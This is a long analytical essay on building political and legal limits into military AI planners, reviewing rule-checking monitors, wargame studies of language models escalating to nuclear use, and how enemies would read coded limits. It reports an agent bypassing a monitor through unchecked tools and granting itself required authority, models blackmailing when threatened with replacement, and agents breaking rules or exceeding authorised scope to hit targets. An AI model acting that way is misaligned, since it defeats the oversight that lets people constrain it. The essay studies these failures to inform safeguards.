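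The logic can also produce surprising errors when a file is incomplete or inconsistent. The ontology language treats missing information as unknown instead of false. If every strike must have an approving officer and the file names none, the program may infer that an unnamed officer approved the strike, when it should report an omission. If a mission may have only one commander and the file lists two, the program may conclude that both names belong to the same person. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another rule language to avoid such inferences.

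### Rules for language models

A language model can process rules written in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate them into code. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, built a system that searches a list of policies for the three most similar to each command. It gives these to a language model, which proposes an action. The same model, with different instructions, then checks whether the proposal complies. They tested four small models on a simulated checkpoint with drones, ground vehicles and four gates. The best, Gemma-2B, had a 100 per cent success rate and took 4.17 seconds to respond.

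The search is a weak point. One of its measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both. "Send a drone to monitor the north gate" and "A drone must continuously monitor the north gate checkpoint" share 6 of 11 words. But "Bomb the depot at Antung" and "Aircraft must not cross the Yalu" share only the word "the", or 1 of 10. The rule applies because Antung is north of the Yalu, a fact that appears in neither sentence. If the search does not rank the rule in the top three, the model never receives it, and neither does the judge if it is given the same three policies. A judge built from the same model is also likely to repeat some of its mistakes. If the list of political limits is short, supplying all of them every time would be safer.

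Other designs let the language model choose tactics freely but filter the robots' movements. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns roles to four simulated robots defending an area against one to four intruders. A conventional controller plans each robot's path, and a safety filter changes the path as little as possible to keep the robots a minimum distance from one another and from the intruders.

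The filter chooses the movement *u* that minimises

½‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *λε*²,

where *u*₀ is the movement the controller wanted, *ε* is the amount by which the safety condition is broken, and *λ* is the penalty for breaking it. In a simple case, suppose a robot needs 2 units more braking than the controller wants. The filter leaves 2/(1 + 2*λ*) of that undone, which is about 0.1 units when *λ* is 10. A larger penalty reduces the shortfall, but no finite penalty removes it. The standoff distance is therefore a price, although it looks like a barrier.

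The language model can also remove the standoff distance through the role it assigns. A robot with the role "capture" must keep its distance from the intruder, but if the role is "neutralize", the filter drops that limit so that the robot can ram the intruder. This makes sense for a drone interceptor, but a political limit would do little to restrain a planner that could lift it by renaming the mission.

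In a second experiment, the model also had to recognise contacts from pictures. Each contact had a 70 per cent chance of being a hostile drone, 15 per cent of being a bird and 15 per cent of being a civilian drone. The models almost never sent robots after birds, but in 80 games Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a robot after a civilian drone 134 times. A filter that only measures distances cannot correct that mistake. Acharya and colleagues ran all their experiments in a deliberately crude two-dimensional simulation and make no claim about real robots.

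### Five rules, translated

*Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2024) proposes regulating military AI through rules of engagement because they are specific and concrete yet flexible. Arkin told Robohub that fairly simple logic was enough for his purposes because the rules are so explicit in many cases. Some rules are much more explicit than others.

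| Rule | What software could test | What someone must first decide |
|---|---|---|
| No strikes within 5 miles of the capital's centre | The aim point is at least 5 miles away | Whether stray blast or overflight also counts |
| No incendiary weapons | The weapon's label is not on the banned list | How to label a smoke shell that also burns people |
| No pursuit across the border | The aircraft's track stays on its own side | Whether the ban covers missiles and allied aircraft |
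| Fire only on hostile intent | The contact is closing, within 20 miles and ignoring radio calls | Whether those signs mean an attack |
| Civilian harm must be proportionate | Expected deaths do not exceed the target's allowance | How many deaths the target is worth |

The no-strike zone, the banned weapon and the ban on pursuit can each be written as a statement that is plainly true or false of a given plan. People still have to make judgements, but they can do so once, in advance, when they draw the map or compile the list. A flat ban on pursuit is much easier to code than a limited permission. The Joint Chiefs' idea of letting pilots follow attackers six or eight miles into Manchuria would require software to track who had attacked, how recently, and whether the pilot had kept the same aircraft in sight.

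American doctrine defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force. Software can only test for signs of what someone is about to do. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the aircraft for an attacking fighter. The airliner was approaching the ship and did not answer its warnings, so it would have met the test in the table. A rule that also required a descent would have saved the airliner, which was climbing, but an enemy pilot who knew the rule could climb too. A government that wants a precise condition can let its forces fire only after a hostile act, such as a missile launch, but they would then have to accept the enemy's first shot.

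The test for proportionality hides the most judgement behind a number that looks exact. If the limit for a bridge is five expected deaths, the software will approve a strike with 4.8 and reject one with 5.2. It will also treat a 10 per cent chance of killing 48 people as equal to 4.8 certain deaths, which many commanders would not. Software can usefully estimate the harm and look for ways to reduce it, but a person should decide whether the remaining harm is excessive.

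The best-known political limits are mostly precise. The Yalu, the circles round Hanoi and the ban on gas all concern places or classes of weapon. Schelling thought tacit limits had to be this plain so that an enemy could recognise them, and this also lets a program check a plan against them.

### When every step is lawful

Arkin's governor rebuilds its evidence for each proposed attack and judges that attack alone. This works for protecting a hospital, which is off limits regardless of earlier attacks, but works badly for limiting a campaign's total effect. Suppose a government wants to leave an enemy most of its electricity, and forbids any raid that would cut the remaining supply by more than 10 per cent. Ten raids could each obey the rule and together destroy 65 per cent of the supply. If the rule instead capped the total loss at 20 per cent, the software would allow two raids that each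 cut the remaining supply by 10 per cent, for a total loss of 19 per cent, and block a third.

Arkin's design does have one component with a memory, the ethical adaptor, which keeps the running total called guilt. After an attack that does more harm than the robot predicted, it adds

*a*(*β* − *θ*),

where *β* is a weighted sum of the casualties and damage, *θ* is a threshold, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first and eventually of all of them, until people review the mission. In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombed an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm, and killed two civilians, which raised its total. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily. The adaptor also responds only to attacks that go wrong, or that people criticise. A hundred accurate strikes that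 brought a neighbour into the war could leave the total at zero.

Kekatos and colleagues designed their monitor for violations spread over several steps, as when a medical aircraft lost its protection once its manifest mentioned ammunition. The monitor applies rules about place, the order and timing of events, and the content of documents. It tries each of a staff agent's actions on a copy of the simulated world and allows the real action only if the result breaks no rule. The researchers tested it on medical evacuation and supply convoys, with nine violations and nine lawful sequences in each set. The results were identical for both sets, partly because they had built the second to mirror the first.

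| Monitor | Violations that succeeded | Lawful sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Checks each action without memory | 67% | 33% |
| One kind of rule only | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair of kinds | 33% | 0% |
| All three, doubtful cases passed to a person | 11% | 0% |
| All three, doubtful cases refused | 0% | 0% |

Because the monitor without memory could not take earlier steps into account, it missed actions that those steps had made unlawful and flagged actions that an earlier approval had made lawful. The full monitor also missed no violations in 400 randomly varied scenarios for each setting, but these were variations on violations that its designers had thought of. It checks documents only against a list of words, which an agent could avoid by rephrasing.

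They also ran 400 simulated missions with a simple planner that did not know the rules on sharing medical records. The planner broke those rules in 77 per cent of missions without the monitor and in none with it, but completed deliveries fell from 100 to 85 per cent. The 60 missions it abandoned had no lawful destination within reach, so stopping was the right result.

The most useful findings for campaign planning came from attempts to bypass the monitor. Three of the agent's tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent also granted itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers closed both gaps by checking every tool that could have the forbidden effect and by accepting approvals only from someone other than the agent. A campaign monitor would also have to check requests to allies as well as orders to the state's own aircraft,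 and ignore any permission the planner issued. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each AI agent to a named legal person through machine-readable instruments that people can revoke, and discusses treating a mission plan as one of these instruments. It lists testing the proposal among the open questions.

The monitor and the Naval Postgraduate School's proofs would work well together, because the proofs cover every branch of a plan before it starts and the monitor tracks what happens once it is under way. The monitor cannot yet represent a duty to do something in the future, so it could not have enforced Nixon's promise to leave Cambodia by the end of June 1970, though a further rule could have reported a breach on 1 July.

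Someone also has to tell the software which combinations of lawful acts cross a political limit. Bombing coastal radars, mining a port and sending landing ships to sea may each be lawful and within orders, but together they look to a neighbouring state like preparations for an invasion. A government could require its approval for any plan that would complete all three within 30 days, and a monitor could easily enforce that rule. But the monitor would miss a fourth act that officials had not thought to list and that alarmed the neighbour just as much. People who know the neighbour therefore need to review the whole campaign at regular intervals, even when every check has passed.

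## Do current AI models respect limits when they plan or play at war?

A language model that reliably kept to limits by itself would need less outside monitoring. Most experiments so far have tested what models choose when every option is open to them, rather than whether they keep to limits. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario easily shifted their choices. Developers have since replaced those models, but newer tests still borrow from Rivera's design.

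### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the most detailed recent test, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

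In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced its intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, with the first nuclear strike at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions.

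He also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the action would move one to three steps further up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

| Model | Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
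| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All three models described the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but they usually took it. The first column probably overstates the number of actual strikes, because it counts every action ranked at 450 or above, and two of those actions are threats against the enemy's homeland. The last column includes accidents: GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser action to the top of the ladder. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game where the prompt included a warning of an imminent enemy attack.

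GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the type of game. Nine of the games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If its game against itself counts twice, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical strike, and won. Its reasoning resembles the argument from supreme emergency, although only a mining concession was at stake.

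In another game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it said would avoid population centres, but an accident turned them into an attack on cities. The model had given up its limit on weapons and kept its limit on targets, but nothing in its plan could protect the remaining limit from an error in execution.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model took was returning to the start line, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. When a model escalated to nuclear use, its opponent reduced its own level of escalation in the next turn only about a quarter of the time.

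Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked one in its 14 games. Payne calls this a bright line, but 14 games are too few to show that Claude would never attack a city. Even if it would attack cities in 19 per cent of games over the long run, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of playing 14 games without doing so.

### What the game rewarded

Payne's rules penalised restraint. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that answered a tactical nuclear strike (450) with all-out conventional war (100) therefore lost ground. Threats against cities also earned much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a further reason to use one. The models could see the territory change from turn to turn, but not the numbers behind it.

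GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Payne takes this as support for the realist theory that more aggressive states exploit restrained ones. But the scoring rule gave territory to the more aggressive side, so the result was partly built into the game.

Some prompts also encouraged escalation. According to one, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and according to another, "all options must be considered". Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story around it. The contest for minerals is the cleanest case, because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still crossed the threshold in both games it played there.

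None of the scenario prompts banned nuclear weapons, so the tournament measured what the models were inclined to do but did not test whether they would have obeyed a ban.

### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. The team, from the Washington research institute the Center for Strategic and International Studies and from Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge, asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions. The team's experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far a state should escalate in a crisis and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. They put different real countries into each scenario and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

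In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear use ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, which is consistent with a strong reluctance but not with a prohibition.

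The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the answer was typical. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

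Jensen and colleagues then tested whether more alarming wording changed the models' answers. They added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, these sentences increased the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share rose significantly, by 5.4 points. The two sentences always appeared together, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the threat to survival.

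Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when North Korea was deciding and 10 per cent when the United States was. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The models had learned about this self-imposed limit in training, but a new or secret limit would not be in their training data, so a staff would have to supply it.

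### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap arises because Payne reported the share of games in which a model crossed the threshold at least once, while Jensen and colleagues reported the share of individual answers. The tournament involved about 650 choices. At least 32 of them reached the level of a tactical strike, since there were 32 cases of a model doing so at least once in a game. The total could be no higher than 70, because Payne lists 28 such actions that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of 21 games could add at most 42. The rate for individual choices was therefore between about 5 and 11 per cent, much closer to the benchmark's 2 per cent than the figure of 86 per cent of games.

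Even a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike each turn would produce at least one strike in about a third of 20-turn games. The risk would build up in a similar way for a campaign planner that revises its plan every day.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the conditions of the game. A model answering the benchmark had no opponent, no score and no next turn. Payne's models faced opponents that also escalated, and they could see when they were losing. The choice of models explains less, since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The number of nuclear options also explains little, because such options made up a third of Payne's list and two-fifths of the benchmark's. For GPT-5.2, the most likely cause is the deadlines in some scenarios, because it rarely crossed the threshold in open-ended games with the same scoring.

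Neither study had human experts play the same game or answer the same questions. Officials might have used nuclear weapons less often than the models, or they might have responded to Payne's scoring in much the same way.

### Tests of legal limits

Two other studies tested limits from the law of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's design to an air conflict among six invented nations, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five civilian ones such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five with both military and civilian uses, such as a bridge. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

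| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

With six nations each taking up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, a simulation could contain up to 252 actions. Even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4 per cent of that total, but most of its simulations contained at least one.

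Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each type of strike on a civilian or mixed-use target would kill, by averaging the deaths in three past attacks of that type. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of single decisions would have missed this increase. The exact figures deserve less weight, because half of the actions the models could choose from were strikes, which may have encouraged them to attack. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old.

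In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each. The compliance score is how often a model's recommendation obeyed a legal rule when one applied. They also measured how many of the applicable rules each model mentioned and how often it refused to answer. The table shows five of the nine models.

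| Model | Compliance | Refusals | Applicable rules mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

Even the best score is far too low for a hard constraint. If a plan raised ten legal questions and the errors were independent, a model with 92 per cent compliance would get all ten right only 43 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

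Li and colleagues conclude that the models broke rules mostly because they had not recognised that the rules applied. Models that mentioned more of the rules also obeyed more of them, but this is limited evidence because a more capable model would probably do better on both measures anyway. If their conclusion is right, it is fairly good news for political limits, because staff can write "no strikes north of the Yalu" into the instructions instead of relying on the model to infer it. The model would still have to recognise which targets the rule covered.

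Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but broke more rules when it answered. The three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

Compliance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed small models to run on portable hardware. Llama-3.2-3B's score dropped from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent at the strongest compression. An army would therefore have to retest a planner in the exact form its troops would use.

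Three of the nine AI models tested also graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. The checklists probably reduced any bias, but human graders would have made the top scores more convincing.

### Does it help to tell a model to hold back?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter made two non-technical changes to an existing wargame experiment, and the models escalated substantially less throughout the game. They argue that calls to keep such models out of national security work are therefore premature. Li and colleagues found that models broke fewer legal rules when they reasoned step by step before answering.

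These results show that the models' behaviour is adjustable, which is also worrying. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If a change of language can make a model more restrained, some other incidental change could make it less so. A model that escalates less on average may also still break a particular limit.

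The best evidence on whether models obey limits comes from outside military planning. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email and threatened to replace them or thwart their goals. Many resorted to blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues gave AI agents office tasks with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of cases. An AI planner would face similar pressure if bombing a sanctuary raised its score. But a model may take a rule against falsifying figures less seriously than an order not to start a nuclear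 war.

In 2026 leading AI developers also reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests. None of those cases involved a military campaign, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond invented scenarios.

A direct test of political limits would be easy to design. Researchers could rerun Payne's deadline games under four conditions: no rule about nuclear weapons, a stated preference against them, an absolute ban, and a list of actions with the nuclear options removed by software. Comparing the first three would show how much the wording of a limit matters. The fourth would show what the models did when they could not cross the nuclear threshold, including whether they finally chose a concession.

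The test would need many more games than Payne played. If GPT-5.2 obeyed a ban in all eight of its deadline games, researchers could only be 95 per cent confident that it would break the ban in fewer than 31 per cent of such games. Lowering that figure to 1 per cent would take about 300 games without a violation. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, so 300 would produce about 11 million. Few people would read all of that, but software could easily count the violations.

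## Would an enemy believe, or exploit, a limit built into a machine?

A planner could keep a limit perfectly without the enemy knowing. This would defeat a tacit bargain, which works only if each side can see the other holding back. In 1950 Chinese commanders could see American bombers turn away from the Yalu, but an enemy cannot see a limit written into a planner's code.

Governments keep military software secret, partly because it would show an enemy how they choose targets. They can also change it overnight. An army that means to cross a river usually has to bring up troops and bridging equipment, but an engineer can delete a rule without any visible military preparation. If the planner is a learned model, even reading the code may not show an enemy whether the limit will hold. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, pointed out in 2020 that people may not understand how their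 own machines reach decisions, let alone an enemy's.

The enemy can learn from what the planner's forces do, but only slowly. Suppose it starts by thinking there is an even chance that the planner has a hard limit against striking across a border, and that a planner without the limit would strike across it on 2 per cent of days. After *n* days without a strike, the enemy should put the chance that the limit exists at 1/(1 + 0.98ⁿ). This is 65 per cent after a month and reaches 95 per cent after 146 days. Passing up attractive targets is much stronger evidence. If a planner without the limit would have struck on a fifth of days, 14 days without a strike are enough to reach 95 per cent.

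These figures apply only if nobody changes the software. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the government secretly and permanently lifts the limit, the enemy's confidence never rises above 51 per cent, however long the quiet lasts. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, its confidence can reach about 95 per cent.

### When it pays to bind oneself

Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet fails if the seller never hears of it, or if he can persuade the person who took the bet to cancel it.

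An agent with instructions that nobody can change would serve the same purpose. An enemy cannot bribe or frighten an AI planner, which might make it look like the ideal agent, but the government can still lift a political limit. The enemy therefore has to judge the government as well as the machine.

A binding commitment to hold back can also be useful. Schelling noted that a threat of destruction deters an enemy only when it implies a promise to spare him if he complies. An enemy who fears a surprise attack whatever he does may decide to strike first. A believable ban on attacking his missile bases would give him less reason to do so.

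Unlike the house buyer, who binds himself to refuse something the seller wants, a state that binds itself to spare a sanctuary gives the enemy something it wants and may get nothing in return. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, President Clinton said he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo. The statement reassured Congress and nervous allies, but it also meant Serbian commanders could scatter and hide their tanks from aircraft instead of massing them against an invasion. Yugoslavia held out for 78 days and gave way after NATO governments had begun to discuss ground troops openly, though it was under other pressures as well.

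### What Washington told Beijing

An earlier American assurance had failed in Korea. Truman promised in November 1950 that he had no intention of carrying the war into China, but Chinese leaders had little reason to believe him after MacArthur launched a new advance towards the Yalu eight days later.

During the Vietnam War, Washington most needed China to believe that the United States would not invade North Vietnam. President Johnson said in August 1964 that "we still seek no wider war", and his government later publicly guaranteed North Vietnam's survival. American diplomats also gave China assurances in Warsaw, where the two countries' ambassadors met regularly because their governments had no formal relations.

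Beijing sent messages too. In 1950 it had warned through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that it would fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, but officials in Washington distrusted Panikkar and thought China was bluffing. In April 1965 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, gave a new message to President Ayub Khan of Pakistan, who was due to visit Washington. Johnson postponed the visit, so at the end of May the Chinese foreign minister asked Britain's representative in Beijing to pass the message on. It was that China would not start a war with the United States but was prepared for one, and that if the Americans attacked China the war would have no boundaries. The CIA's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (9 June 1965) shows that American analysts were studying Beijing's side of the exchange.

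*Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments, both afraid that the war would spread, reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement. They conveyed it through subtle public signals and quite possibly through confidential messages. China left unclear whether it would send in its army if North Vietnam were invaded, so American officials had to guess. Beijing kept moving industry inland in case of war, a vast programme it had begun in 1964, and it probably relied more on what American forces did each month than on what diplomats said.

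Hanoi could hear the same assurances. A government that expects no invasion needs fewer troops at home, and China's support troops freed more Vietnamese to fight in the South. Nobody knows how many battalions Hanoi would otherwise have kept in the North.

A public promise not to invade can help keep a neighbour out of the war, but it can also free the enemy to move troops to the front. Suppose a wider war would lose the government 1,000 points, and the promise reduces the chance that the neighbour joins from 10 to 4 per cent, which is worth 60 points. If the enemy responds by sending two home divisions to the front, and each loses the government 25 points, the government still gains 10. But if the neighbour's chance of joining falls only to 8 per cent and the enemy still sends both divisions, the government gains 20 points and loses 50. The government does worst when the neighbour doubts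 its promise and the enemy believes it. Telling only the neighbour would not help much if the neighbour is the enemy's ally, as China was.

### Do people believe a threat made by a machine?

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. Moscow did not announce the system during the Cold War, which limited its value as a deterrent.

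In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Russian leaders kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

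In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, whether automated or under human control. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table compares the two kinds of explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
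|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Made people less willing to cross the line | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Made an accidental launch seem more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

The first experiment used stronger wording, stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The later two left that statement out. The MPs' answers are puzzling, because automation made them more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when facing a computer they could not bargain with, or thought backing down from one would be easier to justify.

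In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Russia had turned on the automatic system, so respondents did not have to work out whether it was real. A real enemy would seldom have such clear evidence.

The experiments tested only the credibility of threats, which differs from the credibility of restraint. A threat to launch is believable if one system will carry it out, but a promise not to strike is believable only if every system, and every officer who could act without the software, will hold back. The public also thought an automated system more likely to fire by mistake, which makes a threat more frightening but a promise of restraint harder to trust. Researchers could test the credibility of restraint by reversing the scenario, so that Putin promises to spare NATO territory and respondents learn either that he has given his word or that software enforces the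 promise.

### Signals that nobody understood

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies, with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides. Players changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and China only watched.

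China's AI then ordered a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of such a limited use of force. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. None of this had killed anyone, so China may have thought the risk was low. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

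The American and Japanese side mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in the line of fire. This made that side less likely to escalate, but it also let China choose when the conflict grew.

RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict, and that the speed of the autonomous systems had caused unintended escalation. A single exploratory game cannot show how often this would happen, and other players might have read the blockade differently. Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, also warns in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if one side reduces its attacks to show restraint, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might use the lull to attack. An enemy's planner could discover a sanctuary without being told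 about it, because plans that put supplies there kept scoring well.

### Publish, inspect, demonstrate or conceal

A government has four main ways to handle the visibility of a coded limit.

| Option | What the enemy learns | What it can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the limit | Where the line is, but not whether the software enforces it | Everything behind the line, from the first day |
| Allow inspection | That one copy of the software enforced the limit on the day of the visit | Gaps in the rule, and the values the planner gives to targets |
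| Show it only by conduct | That the planner has not crossed the line so far | Whatever it has tested, such as a depot that survived for a month |
| Keep it secret | Nothing at first | Nothing, until conduct gives the limit away |

Publishing a limit is easy and makes a breach more embarrassing. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game run by two American research institutes, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Its experts thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and unmanned vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, because a predictable drone is likely to have fewer accidents whatever the other side does. A published sanctuary is harder to justify, since the enemy gets much of the benefit.

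Inspection is an old remedy for distrust, but it is harder to apply to software than to missiles. Schelling mentions that ancient rulers deliberately exchanged spies so that each side would receive authentic information. Modern inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they cannot count copies of a program, and a program can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it, and the deception went undetected for years. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its planner, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to confirm that they were looking at the same program, and publishing it would not reveal the program's contents to the enemy in the meantime. It would not prove that the air force was using that program or that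 it had no other.

A state can show its limits through its conduct instead of promising them publicly, but this encourages the enemy to test where they lie. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents gained ground against a predictably restrained GPT-5.2, although the scoring favoured those opponents. A secret limit is harder to exploit and can still stop a staff from drifting into a larger war. But a state cannot bargain with a limit the enemy doesn't know about, and an enemy who wrongly fears an attack on his missiles may fire them early.

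If a limit is meant to reassure a neighbour, the government should usually publish the limit and its exceptions but keep the software secret. The first strike under a secret exception would look like a broken promise. The government should also support the limit with something visible, such as keeping its refuelling aircraft so far back that its bombers could not reach beyond the border. Satellites could see the tankers, and moving them forward would take time and give the neighbour some warning. Similarly, after China promised in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, which probably made the promise more believable than any wording could.

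## Who sets the limits on military AI, and who can lift them?

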